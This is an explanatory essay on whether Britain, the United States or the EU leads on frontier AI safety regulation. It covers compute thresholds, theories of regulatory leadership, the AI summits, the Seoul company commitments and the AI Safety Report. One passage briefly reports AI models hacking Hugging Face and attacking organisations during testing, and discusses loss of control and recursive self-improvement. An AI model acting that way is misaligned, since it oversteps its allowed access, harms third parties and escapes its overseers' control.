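# Who leads on AI safety regulation: Britain, the United States or the European Union, and how to measure it

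## What are the three approaches, and where did the contest to lead come from?

AI safety regulation is the rules, institutions and promises that governments use to try to keep the most capable artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each claimed to lead in it. The EU passed a law, the AI Act, which covers AI across the whole economy and carries fines. American presidents have relied on orders to federal agencies and agreements with AI companies. Britain has no AI statute, but it set up a state institute that tests models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and it brings other governments together at summits.

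### Frontier models, their makers and the harms

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same software can draft a letter, write a program or search a computer network for weaknesses. PLC Magazine (2023) reported that the British government defined frontier models for its 2023 summit as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition depends on "today's" models, the threshold rises as models improve, and a model that counted in 2023 would not count now.

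This generality has been awkward for lawmakers because product-safety law usually sorts products by their use, with different tests for toys and lifts, for example. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, followed that pattern in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. A model with no fixed use fits the pattern badly, and European lawmakers later added separate duties for the developers of the models themselves, which form the part of the Act that bears on frontier safety.

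Regulators of frontier models worry about loss of control and about misuse, such as using a model to break into computer systems or to develop a chemical or biological weapon. There is already some evidence of misuse in cyber attacks. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the British prime minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Reports are an imperfect measure, since victims may have become quicker to suspect AI, but a jump of that size is hard to explain by reporting habits alone.

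Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. In the summer of 2026 this stopped being purely hypothetical, at least on a small scale. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The larger fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. In a letter that the prime minister read to MPs, AISI's staff wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really,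 really badly" at one in four, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), though this is a personal judgement that no one has a method for checking.

Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and most of those are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google's parent company. France has Mistral, and several Chinese developers also build strong models. The three governments therefore have unequal power over the leading companies. The United States can summon, license or sue its own companies. The EU has power over them through its market, since anyone who offers a model in the 27 member states must follow EU law. Britain has a smaller market, and its main asset is technical expertise that the companies are free to decline. European enforcement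 also quickly becomes a matter of foreign policy. Bloomberg noted that President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### The instruments

Governments have used five kinds of instrument. They differ mainly in who can undo them and in what a developer risks by ignoring them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | What a developer risks by ignoring it | Example |
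|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature, or in some systems a court | Fines, orders, exclusion from the market | The EU's AI Act |
| Executive order | The US president | The same or any later president | Nothing directly; the order binds federal agencies | Joe Biden's order of October 2023 |
| Code of practice | Experts and officials, under a statute | The body that approved it | Nothing for declining to sign, but the statute still applies | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
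| International declaration | Several governments | Any signatory, by ignoring it | Nothing | The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 |
| Voluntary commitment | A company, often at a government's request | The company | Embarrassment, or pressure for a law | The White House accord of September 2026 |

An executive order can have more force than its row in the table suggests when the president uses powers that Congress granted long ago. Biden required developers of certain powerful models to share safety test results with the government under the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War. Trump's officials have used export controls in a similar way. According to an opinion article in the Observer, the Commerce Department suspended access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 and restored it three weeks later, without a new law. But a later president can easily revoke such orders,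 as Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code. Signing gives them an accepted way to show compliance, and those that refuse must show it by other means. The White House accord is also voluntary, but a company that leaves it has no underlying legal duty to meet.

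Whichever instrument a government picks, it has to specify which models are covered. Capability is hard to define and hard to know before a model exists, so lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For models of the usual design a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and $D$ is the number of pieces of text (tokens) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about $10^{26}$ operations. Biden set his reporting line there. The AI Act has a line ten times lower, at $10^{25}$, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model is a "systemic-risk model" and places extra safety duties on its developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, returns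 to $10^{26}$, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A compute threshold is practical because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it, and universities and small firms fall well below it. But compute measures what goes into a model, and better methods let developers get more out of the same amount. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, and it can cover older models that no longer count as frontier. The AI Act lets the Commission deal with the first problem by designating a model below the threshold.

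### October to December 2023

The contest to lead took shape in under six weeks, although the work behind it was older. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT. The British government published a white paper in March 2023 that left AI to each sector's existing regulators and proposed no new law or regulator. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety and told a technology conference that he wanted to make Britain the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

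The United States moved first, when Biden signed his executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 30 October, two days before Sunak's guests arrived. The White House said the order would ensure that "America leads the way" in seizing the promise of AI and managing its risks. The timing is the only evidence that Biden meant to upstage Sunak.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU. The declaration was a non-binding statement about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. Sunak launched Britain's AI Safety Institute on the second day (it took its present name in February 2025), and the American government used the occasion to announce an AI safety institute of its own. Although the two governments were rivals for leadership, the United States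 also agreed to work with the British institute. Five days after the summit, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, confirmed that Britain would not introduce an AI law, even though Sunak wanted the country to be the home for global regulation.

Meanwhile, the EU's AI Act was in some danger. France, Germany and Italy argued in November that developers of general-purpose models should face codes of conduct instead of binding duties, partly out of concern for European start-ups. On 8 December, after three days of talks, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement that kept binding duties. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, called the EU the "very first continent to set clear rules for the use of AI". The Act became law in 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since.

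The EU still makes that claim. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission calls the law the "first-ever legal framework on AI" and says it positions Europe "to play a leading role globally". But China's binding rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, so the EU was first only with a general law that covers AI across sectors. The other two claims were no more precise. Sunak was talking about a place where governments would meet and experts would work, and the White House about the country that already had the leading companies. All three claims could be true at once, which helps to explain why the argument over who leads has lasted.

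### Where the three stand in December 2026

Britain has raised its ambitions without yet changing its law. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of the technology for public good. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 group of large economies, over which Britain presides in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The bill he promised that day covers the cyber defences of essential services and data centres and would place no safety duties on the developers of frontier models. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that presented itself as a global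 leader while struggling to agree on how far rules should go, which still seems fair. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, whose work still depends on the companies' cooperation (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). Burnham claims less for Britain than Sunak did, telling MPs that it had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and speaking of its "convening role".

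The United States has no federal statute on frontier safety, though its government is more involved than it was a year ago. In June Trump signed an order under which officials ask companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In September he signed a further order and a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, and the vice-president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The American counterpart of AISI has changed its name twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is about $10 million a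 year, roughly an eighth of AISI's (Associated Press, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). Several states have passed AI laws, and the administration has spent a year seeking pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, through an order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). Congress may now act. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, and one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. But her Republican co-sponsor had not accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the Democrats' majorities fall short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

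Of the three, only the EU has a jurisdiction-wide law in force under which a frontier developer can be fined for neglecting safety. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission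 had sent questions and was assessing the answers. In July the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026), but the duties for general-purpose model developers stayed in force.

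## What would it mean for a jurisdiction to lead?

Political scientists who study environmental policy were already familiar with rival claims to leadership like those of 2023. Governments had called themselves leaders for passing strict laws, brokering treaties or just going first. The definitions these scholars worked out apply reasonably well to AI.

### Leaders, pioneers and what they lead with

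Liefferink and Wurzel (2016), in *Environmental leaders and pioneers*, separated two kinds of state that earlier writers had often lumped together. A pioneer is ahead of other states but mainly concerned with its own policy, while a leader tries to get others to follow. The difference is intention, so a pioneer can still end up with followers. Sweden, for example, developed its ambitious chemicals policy for domestic reasons, but it became a model for the EU's chemicals regulation.

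Liefferink and Wurzel ask how ambitious a state is at home and, separately, how ambitious it is abroad, which gives four positions:

| | Low ambition abroad | High ambition abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambition at home** | Laggard | Symbolic leader |
| **High ambition at home** | Pioneer | Pusher |

A symbolic leader urges other states to do what it has not done itself. A pusher acts at home and presses others to do the same. A constructive pusher acts first and hopes its example will persuade others, while a conditional pusher adopts costly measures only if other states adopt similar ones, because it cares more about its companies competing on equal terms. A government that would bind its AI companies only if its rivals did the same is a conditional pusher at best.

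How a state leads is separate from how ambitious it is. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) distinguishes three forms of leadership in the bargaining through which states set up international institutions. Structural leadership rests on material power, entrepreneurial leadership on skill in putting deals together, and intellectual leadership on ideas that change how the parties see their interests. Young also considered charismatic leadership, but saw no evidence that it played a significant role in bargaining between states. His focus on individuals matters here because a lead that rests on one prime minister's diplomacy may not outlast that prime minister.

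Liefferink and Wurzel use a later version of this list, in which "cognitive" has replaced "intellectual", and add exemplary leadership for states whose conduct others copy. Germany relied on structural leadership in the 1980s. With Europe's largest car industry and car market, it got the other member states to agree to laws introducing catalytic converters and unleaded petrol, despite fierce initial opposition from France, Italy and Britain. A state can also have structural power because it causes much of the problem. China, for example, emits roughly a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide.

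Small states have to rely on diplomacy and expertise, which work best early in policymaking. Denmark did much to set the EU's environmental agenda but had few votes when decisions were made. If AI regulation follows the same course, British expertise will matter most while governments are still working out what the problem is, and less once they bargain over binding duties.

### Regulatory capacity

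A large market does not regulate anyone by itself. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, treated market size as latent power. It determines how much a foreign company or government could lose by refusing to adjust to a regulator's rules. Whether they expect to lose it depends on whether they think the regulator would notice and act. In symbols, they adjust when

$$p \times L > A$$

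where $L$ is the loss from fines or exclusion, which grows with the market, $p$ is the chance, as they see it, that the regulator catches and punishes them, and $A$ is the cost of adjusting.

What raises $p$ is regulatory capacity, which Bach and Newman define as a jurisdiction's ability to formulate, monitor and enforce market rules. They break it into expertise ($E$), coherence ($C$, meaning one clear authority instead of several rival agencies) and the statutory power to impose sanctions ($S$), and they multiply the three:

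$$\text{regulatory capacity} = E \times C \times S$$

Multiplying the three scores can rank regulators differently from averaging them. If one regulator scores 0.6 on everything and another scores 0.9 on expertise and coherence but 0.2 on sanctions, the second has the higher average (0.67 against 0.6) but the lower capacity (0.16 against 0.22). A regulator that scores zero on any of the three has no capacity. Britain's capacity on frontier safety is close to zero for now, however good AISI's scientists are, because no statute lets anyone sanction a developer. It is slightly above zero because AISI can publish what it finds, and Bach and Newman count damage to reputation as a penalty.

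Their evidence comes from industries in which influence did not follow market size. Between 1983 and 1991 American securities markets fell from almost five times the size of the five main European markets combined to less than twice their size. Yet this was when American regulators began to export their rules, which Bach and Newman attribute to the expertise and legal powers of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman, 2008) makes a clearer comparison, between drugs and cosmetics. The United States dominated international drug regulation until the 1990s, having given its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over the industry in 1938. The EU dominated cosmetics regulation, where it had binding lists of banned and restricted ingredients while the United States left most products to a scheme run by the industry. The overall size of the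 two economies cannot explain why the United States led in drugs and the EU in cosmetics. A handful of industries, which Bach and Newman chose themselves, is modest support for their theory, though Bach and Newman (2007) also applied it to data privacy, where Europe had more influence.

Capacity also takes time to build. Bach and Newman observed in their 2008 paper that new markets at the technological frontier often have no domestic rules, which leaves companies to coordinate among themselves. This describes frontier AI before 2023 fairly well.

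### Seven criteria

The theory suggests seven things to look for in a jurisdiction that claims to lead. Liefferink and Wurzel allow that a state may qualify by acting first or by setting the strictest standard, which gives the first two: priority in time, and the binding force and scope of the rules. Bach and Newman's account of capacity adds enforcement and technical capacity. The fifth is leverage over developers, the form that structural leadership takes here. The sixth is the search for followers, which distinguishes a leader from a pioneer. The seventh is effect on safety, because that is the reason for regulating at all.

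| Criterion | Definition | Observable indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in time | Adopting a kind of rule or institution before other jurisdictions do | The dates of proposal, adoption and entry into force |
| Binding force and scope | The legal safety duties on frontier developers, and the share of models and developers they reach | The duties, thresholds and penalties in the legal text |
| Enforcement | The use of legal powers to make developers comply | Formal information requests, investigations, orders and fines |
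| Technical capacity | The ability of a government's own staff to test models and check developers' claims | Specialist staff, budget and the number of models they test |
| Leverage over developers | What a government could withhold from developers or impose on them | The size of its market, and the location of headquarters, chips and data centres |
| Followers | Governments or companies elsewhere that adopt its rules or methods because of its example or pressure | Copied provisions, and companies that apply its rules worldwide |
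| Effect on safety | The reduction in serious risk that would not have happened without its action | Documented changes in developers' conduct, such as a repaired flaw or a delayed release |

All of these indicators can mislead. Which jurisdiction came first, for example, depends on which event one picks. Of these three, the EU was the first to make a proposal (April 2021), and the United States was the first to impose a duty on frontier developers (October 2023). Being first may also matter less than it seems. Liefferink and Wurzel give the example of a state that introduces the first carbon tax and is then overtaken by followers with higher ones.

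How thorough a set of rules looks is a poor guide to its binding force and scope. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records legal force separately because voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty.

Few fines may mean that a regulator is not enforcing its rules or that companies obey them. A count of fines would also miss most of the FDA's power over foreign drug makers. Most of them feared it far more than their own regulators, according to Bach and Newman, because no drug could reach American patients without its approval.

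Staff and budget figures don't measure access to companies' models. If companies stopped giving AISI that access, its capacity would shrink even if its budget stayed the same. Measures of leverage have a similar flaw, since a government may never use its power over companies, perhaps because it depends on them for growth and tax revenue.

It is easy to overcount a jurisdiction's followers, because two governments can adopt similar rules in response to a similar problem. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading, and by 1998, 83 of 97 did. Bach and Newman rejected the explanation that the bans simply came with maturing markets, partly because Germany had resisted a ban until 1994 and London had been the world's second financial centre under private self-regulation. Claims that a country has copied a European or British AI rule should be checked against other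 explanations in the same way.

Effect on safety matters most and has the weakest indicator. A developer that delays a release after a government test might have delayed it anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the test. Researchers understandably measure what they can count instead. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) reported that Britain had published more national AI policies than any country except the United States, but added that this was not evidence of better outcomes. Prabhakar and colleagues score policies' written provisions and do not estimate their results.

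If Bach and Newman are right to multiply the criteria rather than add them, high marks for technical capacity cannot make up for a zero on enforcement, and an index that averages the criteria could score such a jurisdiction too high.

### Four hard cases

Biden's executive order still counts as a first rule, but a later government repealed it, which ended its binding force and any prospect of enforcement. Others can still adopt a rule after the country that proposed it has abandoned it. The United States got emissions trading into the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 against European opposition and then failed to ratify the treaty, but the EU went on to run its own emissions trading scheme. Something similar may be happening with Biden's compute threshold, which has reappeared in the FRONTIER Act. A claim to lead therefore needs a date. The United States can reasonably say that it led for part of 2023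 and 2024, but this does little to support a claim to lead in December 2026.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were strict and binding for their first year, until August 2026, but the regulator could not yet enforce them. Such a law meets the test of binding force and fails the test of enforcement, but it may already affect conduct, because $p$ in the formula above is an expectation. A developer that expects fines has reason to prepare. If the regulator gets its powers but does not use them, $p$ falls and the law loses most of its effect. Bach and Newman expect influence to lag behind institutional change, as it did in American securities regulation, where the Securities and Exchange Commission dates from the 1930s, gained important powers in the 1960s and began exporting its rules in the 1980s. Within months of the EU getting its powers, it is too early to mark it down for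 having few followers or to credit it with followers it might gain later.

Britain convenes other countries but has no AI safety law of its own. It looks like a symbolic leader in Liefferink and Wurzel's scheme. Their closest parallel is the Netherlands, which brokered a way for EU countries to share their joint Kyoto target but conspicuously lacked ambition at home. The label seems a little harsh, because they associate symbolic leadership with window-dressing, and Britain's well-funded institute for testing models is more than that. Britain meets the test of technical capacity and may well have followers for its institute and summits, but it fails on binding force and enforcement.

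Liefferink and Wurzel also describe how a symbolic leader can be held to its own rhetoric, as when EU institutions press a member state to meet ambitions it has proclaimed. Britain has left the EU, so this pressure has to come from inside the country, as with the Commons committee's call for an AI Safety and Security Bill. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2023 that Britain could become a "reluctant follower" in AI governance. A country runs that risk when it convenes others and waits for them to legislate.

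A government that hosts the AI companies but declines to regulate them has the most leverage but does worst on most of the other criteria. In this literature, a state can hold structural power for years without using it to lead. The United States under Trump comes close to this case but doesn't quite fit it, because the suspension of two Anthropic models in June showed that it has real leverage when it chooses to use it. *Leaders, Pioneers, and Followers in Environmental Governance* (Liefferink, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) notes that research now also covers leadership below the national level, so an American state could in principle lead even if Washington does not.

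In environmental policy, Liefferink and Wurzel do not count diplomacy that waters down or blocks an agreement as leadership. The same rule makes sense for AI safety, so the host would not be leading if it persuaded other governments to hold back as well, even though it would have followers. This assumes that the regulation in question would have reduced risk. Someone who thinks a given regulation makes AI more dangerous will reject that assumption, and that dispute is about the regulation's effect on safety.

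### Does the strictest regulator lead?

Many people who say that the EU leads seem to have a simple measure in mind, which is that its rules are the toughest. The measure has a respectable history. Liefferink (2009) ranked environmental leaders and laggards by the gap between each country's policy and the strictest policy in the sample, across 40 issues and 24 countries. Spelled out for AI, the argument from strictness goes like this:

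1. Developers bear only part of the cost when a frontier model causes serious harm, so if left alone they take too few precautions.
2. Binding duties make developers take more precautions, and stricter duties make them take more still.
3. Developers cannot afford to give up a large market, so they comply with its rules and often apply them worldwide.
4. Other governments then adopt similar rules, partly because companies in the strict jurisdiction want foreign rivals to carry the same burden.
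5. The jurisdiction that does most to prevent harm, at home and through its followers, is the leader in AI safety regulation.
6. Therefore, among jurisdictions with large markets, the strictest regulator leads.

I would not want to dismiss this too quickly.

The first premise is ordinary economics, and the fourth has some historical support. Bach and Newman, drawing on earlier work by David Vogel, describe how strict standards put local producers at a disadvantage, so those producers join campaigners in lobbying for the same standards abroad. But this mechanism fits frontier AI poorly, because Europe has few frontier developers to do the lobbying.

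Strictness is also a less reliable measure for AI regulation than for environmental regulation. Limits on exhaust fumes can be compared on a single scale, but no such scale exists for judging whether a duty to report test results on every large model is stricter than a duty to reduce risk on a few of them.

The most serious objection is to the second premise, because a strict rule can miss the risk. Roberts and colleagues wrote in May 2023 that the draft AI Act was arguably already struggling with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and that lawmakers were having to revise it. Environmental policy had a similar problem with biofuels, which governments promoted to reduce fossil fuel use and critics now blame for wasting scarce farmland.

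Defenders of strict rules can reply that lawmakers fix such gaps, as the EU did when it added duties for developers of general-purpose models. Roberts and colleagues doubted that such fixes would be possible once the Act had passed. They were too pessimistic about whether it could be amended, since the EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026, and the Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold. But the 2026 change postponed duties, which is politically easier than adding them. The reply therefore supports only the weaker claim that strict duties help when they address the right risk and someone keeps them up to date.

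Another objection is that rules drive development elsewhere. France, Germany and Italy raised a version of it in 2023. The usual answer is that a developer gains nothing by moving its laboratory, because the AI Act still applies unless it gives up its European customers. Cosmetics companies also had to choose between following EU rules and losing European customers. Bach and Newman found that many American firms thought it cheaper to use the EU's standards everywhere than to make different products for different markets.

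Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, went further and argued that clear rules would help growth, because developers could predict what the law required and businesses could use frontier models with less worry about safety. They also hoped for a "London Effect", in which a well-designed British law would shape conduct abroad. Both are predictions from an expert meeting about a bill that the government has still not introduced, and the London Effect is the more doubtful because Britain's market is smaller.

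The comparison with cosmetics is also weaker than it looks. A manufacturer that sells two versions of a face cream needs two production lines, whereas an AI developer can easily release a model in one region and hold it back in another. Keeping a face cream out of Europe also protects Europeans from it, but people elsewhere can use a model withheld from Europe to attack a European hospital's computers. Exclusion from the market, the EU's heaviest sanction, therefore only partly protects its citizens from a dangerous model.

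## What has Britain's summit diplomacy produced?

The usual argument for an international agreement is that market exclusion has limits, and Britain has sought such an agreement since 2023. Its efforts have helped produce written promises by AI companies and a scientific report that many governments support. They have not produced a binding rule, and Britain has not passed one at home either.

### The summits

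Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second with South Korea. Other countries have hosted the summits since, and Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Main promises | Safety's place on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | To identify shared risks from frontier AI and make policies to match | The whole subject |
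| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | To make national rules work together, and to develop thresholds for severe risk | One of three aims, beside innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China and India but not Britain or the United States | Open, ethical and trustworthy AI, wider access and sustainability | Part of one theme, "Trust in AI" |
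| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including Britain, the United States and China | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | One of seven themes |

Safety received less attention as the summits grew. Bletchley brought together 29 governments and executives from a handful of companies, whereas more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. Most of those countries have no frontier developer to regulate and worry more about not having the technology, so a larger meeting was likely to spend more time on access. The hosts also had their own priorities. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced nearly €110 billion of private investment in French AI and called on the EU to simplify its rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

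In Seoul, ministers promised to work out, in time for the Paris summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. The Paris summit ended without them. When a House of Commons committee listed the gaps in British safeguards in November 2026, the lack of agreed thresholds was still the first item.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign in Paris

The two governments gave different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and American officials reportedly disliked the draft's references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI. A Downing Street spokesman said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security, according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’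 concerns*. He denied that Britain was following the American lead.

The British explanation is partly convincing. The Paris statement said little about security, and ministers evidently had security in mind, since three days after the summit Britain changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". But Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was hardly more practical, and a year after Paris it signed another general, voluntary text in New Delhi. Britain has made the same choice as the United States at all four summits, signing the main text at three and refusing in Paris. Four summits are too few to prove that Washington's position decided Britain's, but the pattern doesn't fit well with a principled objection to vagueness.

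### The Seoul commitments

Companies made the most concrete promises of the summit series. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit and four joined later. The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and three Chinese companies: MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI.

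Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under the commitments it should work roughly like this:

1. The company assesses a model's risks during development and before release.
2. It sets thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable.
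3. It explains how it will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. If it cannot do so, it does not develop or release the model at all.

The companies also promised to make named people responsible for these commitments, and to be open about how they carry them out unless that would create danger or expose commercial secrets.

The fourth step is a strong promise, but how much it binds a company depends on the second, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can keep its word by setting them high. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee heard that companies do apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

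Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The other eight included IBM, Samsung, Mistral and all three Chinese firms, and none of them was penalised. At most nine of the twelve frameworks can be credited to the summit, because Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its first one four days before the Seoul meeting. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in roughly the last week before the Paris deadline, and the commitments are the most likely reason for that timing. xAI also met the deadline, though only with a draft. The commitments did change what some companies did, but publishing a policy does not in itself reduce risk.

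The best-known dispute over compliance concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025. Google published the model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and limits, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in frontier development, organised the letter. According to PauseAI UK's *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, TIME magazine then confirmed that Google DeepMind had not given AISI access to the model before release. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

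The complaint about the model card seems fair, because a company that has promised openness should not let the public use a model for weeks before describing its risks. The complaint about access is weaker, because the Seoul text does not oblige companies to show a model to British officials before release. Under the text, companies should consider outside evaluations where appropriate, including by their home governments, and Google's home government is that of the United States. They should also explain how outsiders take part, if they do.

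An agreement made at Bletchley included government testing of models before release, but compliance was patchy from the start. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee wanted the next government to identify any company that had refused access.

Later diplomacy has nonetheless built on the Seoul promises. In November 2026, France launched a new declaration on AI safety that lists them among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed both. Google, Meta and xAI had signed in Seoul but were not among the new declaration's signatories at its launch.

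### The International AI Safety Report

The other concrete result, which came out of the Bletchley summit, is a regular review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. An interim edition appeared for the Seoul summit, the first full edition on 29 January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit.

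About 100 experts contribute to the report, drawing on published research. A panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. AISI supplies the secretariat. People often compare the report to the UN climate panel's assessments, but governments approve that panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's method is faster and stops any government from removing a finding it dislikes. However, no government has formally accepted the findings. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so governments can welcome it without committing to act.

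There is little evidence that governments use the report. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first full edition to the chair of the Commons science committee on the day it came out, in a letter that opened with the government's plans for growth. The report was also due to be discussed at the Paris summit, but the summit's statement contained little about the risks the report described. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice, so some of the report's ideas may have reached European rules through him, but it would be hard to separate the report's influence from his own.

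American support has also weakened. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The report is still useful to diplomats, who would otherwise have to argue about the facts before arguing about rules. For now it is more a British contribution to knowledge than a step towards regulation.

### The law that Britain has not passed

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". A draft bill was due by the end of that year. Neither the bill nor a consultation that the government had signalled for autumn 2025 appeared, according to a Computer Weekly opinion article, *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026). The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no such bill, and the next is not expected before late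 2027, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The government could introduce a bill before then, but it has chosen to seek international agreement first, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body that could impose sanctions. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a scheme that looks much like the EU's. Riskier systems would carry heavier duties, some uses, such as subliminal manipulation, would be illegal, and everyone in the supply chain would have to check for risks to human rights. The committee's subject is much wider than frontier safety, but it also objected that no regulator can test a model before release or block a dangerous one.

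The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has a more drastic bill of his own, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of "artificial superintelligence", defined as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, according to another commentary on Mondaq (2026). A developer cannot easily test whether a system would meet that definition before it exists, so the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into building one. In practice most of the regulation would apply to these precursors, and the bill's effect would depend on how officials defined them.

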